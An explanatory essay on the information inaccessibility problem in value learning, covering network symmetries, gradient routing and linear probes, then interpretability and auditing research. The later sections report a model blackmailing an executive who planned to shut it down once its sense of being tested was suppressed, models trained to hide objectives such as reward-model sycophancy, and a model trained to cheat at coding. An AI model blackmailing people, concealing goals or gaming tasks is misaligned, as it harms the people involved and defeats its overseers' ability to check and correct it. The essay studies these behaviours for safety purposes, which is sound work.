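# The information inaccessibility problem in value learning, and proposals to solve it with innate proxy signals

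## How a learning agent comes to have concepts and values

A machine that learns forms its own concepts during training, and before training nobody can write a program that will reliably find a given concept inside it. A designer who wants the machine to care about honesty therefore cannot tie a reward directly to its concept of honesty. Alex Turner named this obstacle information inaccessibility in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), and argued that it applies to evolution too, since the genes that shape what a person cares about are fixed before that person learns any concepts. Jacob Cannell, Steven Byrnes and others reply that evolution gets around it with simple built-in signals, and that programmers could do something similar.

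Turner's example is an AI that values trees for their own sake. Before training, a programmer can't write code that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world and scores its plans by the count, because the AI doesn't have such a model yet. It has only a very long list of random numbers. Training will change these numbers until the AI can recognise oaks and predict what a chainsaw does to them, and it may well end up with a concept of "tree" much like a human one. But the programmer can't say beforehand which numbers will encode that concept, or how.

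### Networks, training and concepts

Those numbers belong to a neural network, a program that consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each unit holds a number, its activity, which it computes from the units that feed into it. If their activities are x₁ to xₙ, the unit multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

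activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The network stores its weights, which change only during training, while its activity changes with each input. Given a photograph of an oak, the first layer of units computes its activity from the pixels, the second layer computes its activity from the first layer's, and so on until the output. The output might be a single number that engineers interpret as the probability that the picture contains a tree.

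Before training, the program sets the weights at random, a step called random initialisation, so its output for the oak is noise. The starting weights need to differ because units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn to compute different things.

In supervised learning the programmer supplies examples together with the right answers: ten thousand photographs, say, each with the label "tree" or "no tree". The training program measures the error E of the network's output on an example. It then works out, for every weight, how E would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

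w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. After millions of such steps the outputs are mostly right, but no one has decided what a unit in the middle of the network should stand for.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which is any system that chooses actions, without giving it right answers. The agent tries things out, and a reward function returns a number for how well it did. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kind of behaviour that preceded high reward more likely. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives the example of the chess engine AlphaZero, whose reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The engine learns all of its strategy from this reward. A programmer can write this reward function exactly, because checkmate is a fact about the position on the board and the programmer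 chose the format in which the program stores positions. In contrast, a network that learns the concept of a tree develops its own format for representing trees.

An agent that plans ahead also has to predict. It can learn to do so by guessing what its camera will show next and correcting itself against what the camera does show, so no human has to label anything. A network that gets good at this must represent in its activity what is in the world and how it behaves. This learned internal representation, which the agent uses to predict and plan, is its world model. A learned concept is a pattern of internal activity that the agent has learned to use for some kind of thing, such as "tree" or "mother".

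An agent can have a concept of something without caring about it. For example, an AI that planned clear-cutting for a timber company would need an excellent concept of "tree", but it wouldn't need to care about trees.

### Reward, expected reward and value

The reward signal that drives training, the agent's prediction of reward, and what the agent ends up valuing are different things with similar names. Suppose a small child's grandfather buys her a cinnamon bun every Saturday at the corner bakery.

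The reward signal is an event. When sugar touches her tongue, circuits that were in place at birth respond, and their response changes connections elsewhere in her brain. The signal is a response to sugar and does not refer to buns or bakeries.

Her prediction of reward is something she learns. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* describes the standard method, temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton worked out as a graduate student in the 1980s from mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning. The learner continually predicts the reward to come and corrects the prediction by what arrives. If V is the prediction attached to a situation, the correction is

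V(now) ← V(now) + α · [reward + γ · V(next) − V(now)]

where α sets how fast the learner revises and γ, usually a little under 1, discounts what lies further off. Put α at one half, γ at 1, and the reward for eating the bun at 1. With the bun in her hand, the child's prediction is 0 on the first Saturday; after she has eaten, it is 0.5, then 0.75 after the second bun and 0.875 after the third. The shop door pays out nothing, but it comes just before the bun and so picks up part of the bun's prediction: 0 after the first visit, 0.25 after the second, 0.5 after the third. In time the street corner follows. The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons in the brain closely parallel it.

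The child's values are the considerations that end up steering her choices. Suppose that at thirty she lives in another city, hears that the bakery is about to close, and sends money to save it, though she does not expect to eat there again. She is motivated by the bakery, a learned concept of a particular place, and no longer by sugar. A theorist might say that an old prediction is still attached to the bakery even though she knows better, or that she has come to value the bakery for its own sake. Either way, an explanation of her choice has to mention the bakery.

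An agent's prediction of reward is different from its values, though reinforcement learning terminology can obscure this. Textbooks call the prediction, V, the "value function", and many artificial agents choose whichever action has the highest V, so the two overlap. On the Saturday when the baker forgets the sugar, the child gets no reward, but expects as much as ever until the first bite and probably stays fond of the bakery afterwards.

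The same buns on the same mornings could have left her attached to cinnamon, to outings with her grandfather, or to sweetness itself, rather than to the bakery. All of these were present when the reward arrived, and the signal alone does not determine which of them she will value as an adult. Anyone trying to instil a particular value with a simple signal faces the same problem.

In slides on what reward might correspond to in people, de Font Reaulx finds it puzzling that reward is supposed to be both simple enough to match an innate signal and the thing the agent is trying to achieve. In the bakery case, sugar is simple enough to match an innate signal, but the agent is trying to reach the bakery. Turner avoids the puzzle by denying that reward has to be a goal. He sees it as a cause that shapes the agent's thinking, which leaves open what the agent comes to pursue. In the discussion under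 *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one objector argues that Turner's thesis fails even for the simple class of algorithms to which he confined it, because training can produce a network that itself learns as it runs (meta-learning). Some agents may therefore end up pursuing reward, but that would be a fact about those agents and would not follow just from their having been trained with reward.

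### The programmer and the genome

Much of the argument about information inaccessibility compares two designers, the human programmer and the genome. The genome is a designer only figuratively, because no one planned the outcome; natural selection kept the variants whose bearers left more offspring.

The Asterisk essay names three ingredients of modern AI research, all of which a programmer fixes before learning starts: the architecture (which units connect to which), the learning rule (how errors change weights), and the training signal. The programmer usually picks the training data or practice environment too. According to the essay, researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes (2026) writes that the source code of any future AI that learns as the brain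 does will have a slot for the reward function. He says programmers can put whatever they like there, but nobody yet knows what reward function would make the AI care whether people live or die.

The genome specifies a similar list of things. On Turner's account, these are the brain's learning architecture, the broad systems for reinforcement learning and for learning by prediction, and settings that differ from region to region. The genome can also attach fixed detectors to the senses, because its building instructions determine where sensory nerve cells lie, such as those of the retina. It has no direct way to reward an animal for leaving descendants. The Asterisk essay points out that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced rewards for more immediate things, such as food, warmth and play, which stand in for survival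 and reproduction.

A programmer who chooses the algorithm and the data helps produce the trained network's concept of "tree", and a genome helps produce an adult's concept of death. Turner accepts this, but claims that helping to produce a concept does not give either of them a circuit that detects when the agent is thinking of it.

The programmer's position differs from the genome's in other ways, and these differences limit what a programmer can learn from the genome. Evolution had an enormous number of tries and no foresight, as Turner says, whereas people can plan but may get very few tries at a highly capable AI. A programmer can choose what a network sees, stop it halfway through training, look inside, copy it and start again. A genome cannot choose a child's experiences or change in response to what one brain has learned, although it can encode changes that happen later in life. A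 comment on *The heritability of human values* gives the example of puberty, when sex drive rises because the body has developed, with no learning involved.

The comparison is still useful because we know what the genome achieves. Most people come to care about their families and friends, even in very different surroundings. If genes can bring this about without access to the concepts of "family" and "friend", then some fairly simple arrangement is enough, and a programmer might be able to copy it.

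### A hypothesis about the brain

Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* develops this comparison into a hypothesis that the brain has two parts. The Learning Subsystem comprises the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, amygdala and some other regions, and it learns from scratch. Like a network with random weights, it produces nothing useful until experience has tuned it. The Steering Subsystem comprises mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome fixes most of its circuitry, which carries out instincts and sends the Learning Subsystem the reward and other signals that train it. In the bakery story, the circuits that respond to sugar belong to the Steering Subsystem, and the concept of the bakery forms in the Learning Subsystem. On this hypothesis, a squirrel's cortex works in much the same way as a human's, and the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its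 Steering Subsystem rewards different things from a human's.

In Byrnes's account, both parts of the brain can change. The Steering Subsystem can keep counts and shift its priorities, which Byrnes compares to the programming instruction a = a + 1. That instruction changes a stored number every time it runs, but nobody would call it a learning algorithm. A system that learns from scratch can also have built-in structure. An image-recognition network has a definite wiring plan before it has seen any pictures, but it learns from scratch in Byrnes's sense because its weights start out random.

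This division is still a hypothesis. Chen and Macosko, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, propose the same two subsystems and add another region, the pallidum, to the steering side. They want to explain why cell atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats largely the same types. One would expect this pattern if the genome specified many special-purpose circuits in the deep regions and a general learning machine in the cortex. But a count of cell types cannot show that the cortex begins without knowledge, which is the disputed part of the hypothesis. Byrnes lists the psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject it. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic, calls the theory far from validated in its details.

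If the hypothesis is roughly right, the Steering Subsystem is in the tree programmer's position. It has to train an agent whose concepts it does not contain, and Byrnes thinks it does so with the help of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. The programmer faces two questions. First, can she find the concept of "tree" inside the agent, at least after training has produced it? In *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes lists a harder version of this as an open problem: working out which variables in an unlabelled world model correspond to a human being or to human values, if any do. Second, if she cannot find the concept, is there a simpler signal she can write down in advance that coincides with trees often enough during training for the agent to end up valuing trees, rather than something else that was present when the signal fired?

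## Why a designer cannot know in advance where a concept will be stored

Turner argued on 7 July 2022 that a programmer who wants an AI to value trees can't work out beforehand where the concept of "tree" will be stored, and that the genome can't do the equivalent in a brain. If the programmer knew the location, her job would be easy, because she could wire it to trigger reward before training began. *The heritability of human values* places the argument in a series of essays on shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science. Pope thinks people learn most of their values through the interplay of simple built-in reward circuits and their surroundings.

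The argument has four steps:

1. An agent's world model forms in circuits whose connections start out random. This is true of an artificial network, and Turner thinks it is probably true of the human cortex.
2. Nobody can therefore predict, before learning, the place and the code in which a given concept will end up. Place and code together make up the concept's neural address.
3. A hardwired detector needs a fixed input. Its design has to settle, before learning begins, which units or cells it reads and what pattern of activity sets it off.
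4. So neither a programmer nor a genome can hardwire a detector for a learned concept such as "death" or "family".

Turner uses "a detector for death" to mean a circuit that fires when and only when a person is thinking about death. He strongly believes his conclusion about the genome, but he presents it as an inference, not an observation. He doesn't think it requires the cortex to start out wholly random, because a cortex with some structure at birth could still store concepts in unpredictable places. He points out that even the location of the broad region that handles language varies from person to person, and a single concept is a much smaller target.

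Turner lists eleven kinds of thought that, if he is right, no innate circuit can detect. Several involve other people: cheating on a partner, getting scammed, thinking about one's family, noticing that someone has higher status, and seeking power. Others involve well-known errors in decision-making. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket is giving weight to a sunk cost. A patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuses one with a 10% death rate shows a framing effect. Turner doubts that the genome contains circuits that detect such decisions and bias them, or a circuit that detects thoughts about goals and makes people confuse means with ends. The rest are more abstract: telling reality from fiction, thinking about tampering with one's own reward, and going through an ontology shift, a change in the concepts one uses to understand the world.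 A child who learns that dogs consist of cells still loves her dog, and Turner infers that no innate program detects the change in her concepts and transfers her affection to the new ones.

One commenter thought that sunk costs, framing and the confusion of goals were the wrong kind of example, since a brain with limited computing power might make these errors without any detector. Turner replied that limited computing power is compatible with almost any error, so it doesn't explain why people make these particular ones. The objection barely weakens his argument, because the commenter's account doesn't require the genome to have a detector for sunk costs either. The social examples matter more, since most people do care about their families and that needs an explanation.

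### Why the senses are different

Turner accepts that innate detectors can read the senses, because the genome fixes in advance where sensory cells are. His example is a detector for cute faces, connected to the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. The detector might trigger reward whenever it picked up large eyes in a round outline.

Such a detector responds to patterns of light, so it would fire at a doll. It would not fire when a father at the office worries about his baby at home, and therefore can't by itself explain why he cares about a child he isn't looking at. Cannell holds, however, that a detector of this sort can select the right concept while the brain is developing.

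### Reordering the units of a layer

For artificial networks, a little algebra proves part of the claim that addresses are unpredictable. Take a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Let x be the list of inputs, wⱼ the list of weights on the connections into hidden unit j, and aⱼ the weight on its connection to the output. Then

output = a₁ f(w₁·x) + a₂ f(w₂·x) + … + aₙ f(wₙ·x)

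where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. If units 1 and 2 trade places and take all their weights with them, the first two terms of the sum trade places too. The total stays the same for every possible input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule: any reordering of the hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of n units therefore has n! equivalent arrangements, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

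The smallest interesting case is a toy tree detector with three hidden units. Its two inputs are the amount of leaf, L, and the amount of trunk, T, in a picture. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero.

- Unit A computes max(0, L + T) and responds to leaves and trunks alike.
- Unit B computes max(0, L − T) and responds when leaves outweigh trunk, as in a hedge.
- Unit C computes max(0, T − L) and responds when trunk outweighs leaves, as in a telegraph pole.

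The output is A − B − C. An oak with L = 3 and T = 2 gives 5 − 1 − 0 = 4. A hedge with L = 3 and T = 0 gives 3 − 3 − 0 = 0, and a pole with L = 0 and T = 2 gives 2 − 0 − 2 = 0. The three units can stand in 3! = 6 orders, and for the oak these look as follows:

| Order of units | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
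| B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the programmer had attached her wire to position 2 before training, hoping to connect it to the hedge unit, B. She would be right in two of the six cases. Training can't favour those two, because all six networks make the same errors on every picture. Which network she gets depends only on the random starting weights. If the program draws every unit's starting weights the same way and treats all positions alike, each order is equally likely, and in a layer of n units her chance of picking the right position is 1 in n.

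The number of arrangements grows very fast with the number of units. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that each hidden layer can be reordered independently, as long as each unit's weights move with it. Two layers of ten units therefore have about 13 trillion equivalent arrangements.

The inputs can't be reordered freely the way hidden units can. If someone scrambled the pixels of a photograph, the network would probably no longer find the oak. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) makes the same distinction mathematically. In every layered network of this kind, the hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, but reordering the inputs and outputs requires an extra assumption. This closely parallels Turner's contrast between concepts and the senses. The output also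 has a fixed place, because the training program compares it with the right answer there.

Some of the input's order can survive in deeper layers. Many image networks slide small filters across the picture, and *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that rearranging the positions within a filter changes the network's behaviour, because those positions correspond to neighbouring spots in the image. So a programmer may know in advance which units of such a network deal with the top left corner of a photograph, but not which of them will respond to tree bark.

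### Why separate training runs differ by more than order

A slightly more sophisticated detector could find unit B in any of the six arrangements by looking for its incoming weights, +1 for leaf and −1 for trunk. But real networks differ in more than the order of their units, and these other differences would defeat that detector too.

The code for a concept can change even if its location doesn't. If we multiply the weights into unit A by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the unit's activity for the oak rises from 5 to 50, but it still contributes 5 to the output. *Parameter Symmetries* calls this positive-scaling symmetry. It holds for functions like the one in the toy network, and any positive factor works, so every arrangement in the table belongs to an infinite family of equivalent networks. A detector that fired whenever A exceeded 4 would have worked sensibly before the change,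 but afterwards a single leaf (L = 1, T = 0) would set it off.

Two networks can also do the same job with different parts. The toy detector's output can equally come from

2 · max(0, L) − 2 · max(0, L − T)

which gives 6 − 2 = 4 for the oak and 0 for both the hedge and the pole. For amounts of leaf and trunk, which are never negative, the two formulas always agree. But this network has no unit that responds to telegraph poles, and no reordering or rescaling will produce one. A programmer who had planned to read off unit C would find nothing there.

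Similar performance is therefore poor evidence that two networks work the same way internally. In *kh's shortform*, an informal note, kh accepts that training runs from different random starts may reach similar error, but attributes this to the law of large numbers, just as the average of a thousand dice rolls hardly varies. On this view, the runs do not all find the same best set of weights. The note reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much the concepts in two such networks differ.

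A concept also may not have its own unit. The language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, networks whose layers all read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) notes that the individual entries of this list don't usually correspond to interpretable concepts. The concept of "tree" might be a particular mixture of hundreds of entries, so a wire to one of them would pick up only a little of "tree", mixed with parts of other concepts.

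Unlike a genome, the programmer can repeat a training run exactly. If she keeps the random starting numbers, the data and everything else the same, the second run will produce the same network as the first. She could train once, find the concept, and train again with her wire in place. However, the wire is supposed to trigger reward, and the new reward would change the training, so the second network would differ from the one she had studied. She would also need to find the concept in the first network. The algebra does not rule out that a concept could have a predictable position relative to other concepts, but Turner rejects this idea because of how the brains of people born blind develop.

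### Choosing the address during training

All this assumes ordinary training, in which every example can change every weight. Gradient routing, a method developed by Cloud and colleagues, including Turner, lets the programmer decide which part of the network learns from which examples. The network computes its output as usual, but when the correction travels back through the network, a mask blocks the correction everywhere except in the region the programmer has chosen for that kind of example.

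In one experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first sixteen numbers and 5 to 9 to the other sixteen, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder that was given only the second sixteen. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blur every time. Separating the two sets of digits is harder than it may sound, because a network trained on only one set also redraws the other quite well, which suggests that they share many features.

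They then tried to make a transformer with 303 million weights store a concept in a place they had chosen before training. Wherever the next word was "California", they let corrections through to only the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the word that lined up best with that entry, and adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

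This is a real exception to the claim that no designer can know a concept's address in advance, but the programmer has to label the examples that the training program should route. "California" is about the easiest case, since a program can search for the word. Examples of honesty can't be found that way. The labels needn't be complete, because related material tends to collect at the same address without being routed there. After "California", the words most strongly associated with the address were "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". This helps a programmer who has few labels, but it also means that a detector at this address would respond to something broader than California.

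### The trilemma and Turner's credence

People do come to care about their families, and the genome plays some part in this. Turner concludes that at least one of the following must be true:

- The obstacle can be overcome, and the genome overcame it.
- The genome overcame it in some way that AI designers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address the great majority of the concepts and mental events that interest us.

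Turner favours the last possibility. He thinks either that or a method designers could copy would be enormous news for AI safety. Designers could learn something from the genome in both cases, and would learn nothing only if it used a method they couldn't copy.

The three statements are compatible. The genome might have access to a few concepts but not the rest, and one commenter said that it has partly solved the problem but lacks direct access to much else. Cannell, replying to Turner, claimed outright that evolution had repeatedly overcome the obstacle.

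Turner first estimated a chance of under 4% that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he gave about 8% to the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, though he still thought it highly implausible that it had access to most of them. On 29 August 2022 he lowered his estimate to 3%, partly because of a dispute about animal behaviour in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had explained the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate. Daniel Lehrman objected that embryo research traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling a behaviour innate tends to end investigation too early. His objection is a good reason to distrust quick claims of innateness, but it is only loosely relevant to whether the genome can access a learned concept.

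The largest change came on 21 October 2024, when Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of gradient routing. He said it seemed possible, though not clear, that the genome can or does route learning to particular areas of the cortex. A brain has no programmer to supply labels, so some innate circuit would have to supply them, for instance by letting one patch of cortex learn only while a face is in view. Turner's earlier figure of 3% is now out of date, though all these figures are one person's judgement, and the claim they refer to changed over time.

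### What "directly specify" means

Turner concludes that the genome can't directly specify a detector for death, and critics soon asked what he meant by "directly". Ngo remarked that a method one person considers roundabout might count as direct specification to another, so he couldn't tell whether he disagreed with Turner's view or only with his wording.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, went further and called the concept ill-defined. One can ask whether A specifies B under a given encoding, meaning a rule for translating A into B. If nobody fixes the encoding, then anything specifies anything. The genome of a fruit fly specifies the text of *Middlemarch*, provided that the codebook already contains *Middlemarch*. One repair would be to measure how long a program one needs to produce B from A, a quantity known as relative Kolmogorov complexity. But she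 thought that the case of the brain allows something more concrete:

f : G × E → B and h : B → P

G is the set of possible genomes, E the set of environments and B the set of brains. The function f maps a genome g and an environment e to the resulting brain, and h maps that brain to one of its properties, such as a value or a bias. We can then ask how much information g and e each carry about that property.

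Suppose an agency places infants at random in Finnish-speaking or Korean-speaking homes, half in each. Knowing which home a child went to tells us her first language, which is one bit of information, while her genome gives no information about it. The measure therefore gives the sensible answer for language.

It works less well for traits that nearly everyone has. If everybody cares about their family, knowing a person's genome or upbringing doesn't help us predict whether she does, so both quantities are zero. Kosoy also suggested asking what fraction of genomes, or of environments, would produce the trait. This can be informative even for a universal trait, but someone has to decide which possible genomes and environments to count.

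Kosoy had begun with a simpler objection: if human brains reliably converge on an algorithm, the genome has in effect specified it. Turner conceded that he should have been more explicit and gave examples. The human visual cortex reliably develops cells that respond to edges, as image networks do units that respond to curves. He doesn't count either as directly specified, because both arise through learning and depend on the right input. He would count a sunk-cost bias if the genome laid down a circuit that would fire in sunk-cost situations and influence the decision, but not if the bias emerged after the genome set up the brain's broad wiring, its learning process and some reward circuits. Kosoy responded to these examples by calling direct specification ill-defined and proposing her functions instead.

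Another commenter proposed looking for a gene whose only visible effect is that its carriers think differently about seeking power. If such a gene existed, the genome would have fine control over that concept, however indirect the route. Pope replied that he and Turner agreed that genes can push people towards seeking more or less power, and that they wanted to know the mechanism. They weren't defending the view that people are born as blank slates.

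Kosoy's functions describe how strongly genes influence a trait, whereas Turner asks whether that influence runs through a circuit with a fixed input that picks out the concept. If a gene variant dulled the taste of sugar, the child from the bakery story would get less reward from her Saturday bun and might grow up less attached to the shop. Her genome would then carry information about one of her values, even though no gene would contain a bakery detector. Read in this narrower way, Turner's claim is clear enough to be true or false. It is also more modest than his title suggests, because it allows the genome a great deal of influence over what people value.

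### Neighbouring problems

Researchers discuss three other problems in similar words. The oldest comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Turner instead assumes that the AI's concept of "tree" is about trees, and asks how someone else could find it. The two problems are easy to confuse because Byrnes has used Harnad's phrase for a problem very close to Turner's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds that Harnad posed his problem only for AI that works by manipulating symbols. Harnad himself regarded neural networks as a likely part of the solution.

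John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the premise that a person's values are about things in her own model of the world, and asks what those things correspond to in the real world or in another agent's model. This problem would remain even if a designer knew where every concept was stored. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, and an AI that could read her concept of a ghost perfectly still wouldn't know what to do for her.

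Paul Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) uses almost the same term as Turner for information that a model has learned but that people can neither check nor get by training the model on questions they can check. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next may well represent what she is thinking. Christiano's problem is how to get an existing model to report this truthfully, while Turner's arises before there is any model to question.

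## What can be read from a network after training

Once a network has finished training, the programmer no longer has to guess where it keeps its concept of "tree". She can show it pictures, record the activity of its units and look for a pattern that goes with trees. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a list of weights that she fits to the recorded activity. It is one kind of readout, a small trained component that takes the agent's internal activity as input and gives its output at a known place. She fits and checks it in four steps:

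1. She collects pictures and labels each one, with 1 for a tree and 0 for anything else.
2. She runs the trained network on every picture and records the activity of one layer, a list of numbers h.
3. She looks for weights w such that w·h comes as close as possible to the label. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. She tries w on new pictures that she did not use in step 3.

The toy tree detector with units A, B and C shows why this gets round the problem of unpredictable addresses. Its activity is (5, 1, 0) for the oak, (3, 3, 0) for the hedge and (2, 0, 2) for the telegraph pole, and the labels are 1, 0 and 0. The weights that fit exactly are

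w = (0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

If training had left the units in the order C, A, B, the same steps would have given (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25). If A's activity had been ten times as large, they would have given (0.025, −0.25, −0.25). The programmer doesn't need to know the arrangement beforehand, because she uses the labels to find the address.

Step 4 is necessary because three weights can fit any labels for these three pictures. If she had mistakenly labelled the pole as the only tree, the weights (0, 0, 0.5) would have reproduced her labels perfectly. The mistake would show up when she tested the probe on a new picture. A birch with L = 2 and T = 2 produces the activity (4, 0, 0), for which the probe fitted to the correct labels gives 1 and the probe fitted to the mistaken labels gives 0. One layer of a large language model has thousands of entries, so a probe can easily memorise a few hundred examples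 without finding a concept.

### Why finding a concept is not finding a value

Suppose an AI scores each plan it considers by

score = a · profit + b · clean river

where "profit" and "clean river" are numbers that the network computes internally. A probe can read "profit" equally well whether a is 1 or 0. The number a tells us whether the AI pursues profit, and the probe doesn't measure a.

To measure a, the programmer has to intervene. If she adds an amount d to the internal "profit" number and leaves everything else alone, the score changes by a · d. In a real network, researchers find a direction v in the layer's activity that goes with the concept, and then add a multiple of v (steering) or remove the part of the activity that lies along v (ablation):

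h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

If the network's choices stay the same, that direction probably wasn't driving them.

If the choices do change, the programmer still hasn't proved that the network values profit. An AI that wants money only to plant trees also has an *a* above zero, and it would lose interest in profit if someone offered it the trees for free. Removing "profit" might also change the choices only by making the AI worse at arithmetic. The programmer would have to repeat the intervention in varied situations to tell these cases apart.

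### Reading words a model has not written

Each probe requires labelled examples of its concept. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that needs no labelled examples, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers looked for the part of a language model's activity that the model could put into words. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), makes a comparison with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

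Their method exploits the fact that a network's outputs have fixed places. A language model has one output score for every word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The researchers measured how a small change in the activity h of a middle layer would change the activity of the final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

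Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activity into word scores gives one direction in the middle layer for each word. On average over many contexts, activity along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to write "soccer". The researchers call this the Jacobian lens because a table of slopes like J is called a Jacobian.

In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped activity along the "soccer" direction for activity along the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

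They then split the model's representation of a concept into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the rest. The lens part made up 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping just that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the rest did so in 5%. An ordinary probe might well have relied on the rest, which predicts the concept but hardly affects what the model reports.

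The lens can also miss information that the network uses. It covers only concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech.

The clearest effect on a choice came from a test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading, words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The researchers then removed the directions for about thirty words suggesting the scenario was fake, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock". The share of runs in which the model wrote that this was a test fell from 71% to 3%,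 and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

This shows that the model's recognition of the test had helped keep it from blackmail. But the researchers had removed a belief about the situation, not a value. In most of the altered runs the model still declined, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. The experiment didn't identify which representation caused those refusals.

### Searching for an objective that someone has implanted

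Nobody has a list of a language model's true values to check such tools against, so researchers train a model to have a particular hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases while hiding that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

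Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers taught each behaviour through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models admitting it. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

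With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied text openings for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

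Evidence from inside a model could still be decisive. The investigator identified one of the models that were sceptical about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 when it could use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity down into many separate features. Features related to AI governance led it to ask the right questions. Another model faked solutions to coding problems, and its features pointed to programming competitions. This was a strong clue, but the investigator still asked general questions and missed the behaviour. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

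Anthropic researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the chocolate-recommending model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective.

The researchers also examined a model that was first trained on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they asked it for a routine program to check credit card numbers, the words they read from the network included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common before the reinforcement learning began, so they may partly reflect what the model had read about rather than what it was trying to do. Here too it was difficult to tell a concept from a value, even though the researchers knew the model's training history.

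### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

An auditor could also train the model to answer the question directly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, training each further on a narrower set of examples. One copy played down fire risks, and another brought up tidal pools in every conversation. The researchers knew what they had taught each copy, so they had labels. They used these to train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. In a second stage of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

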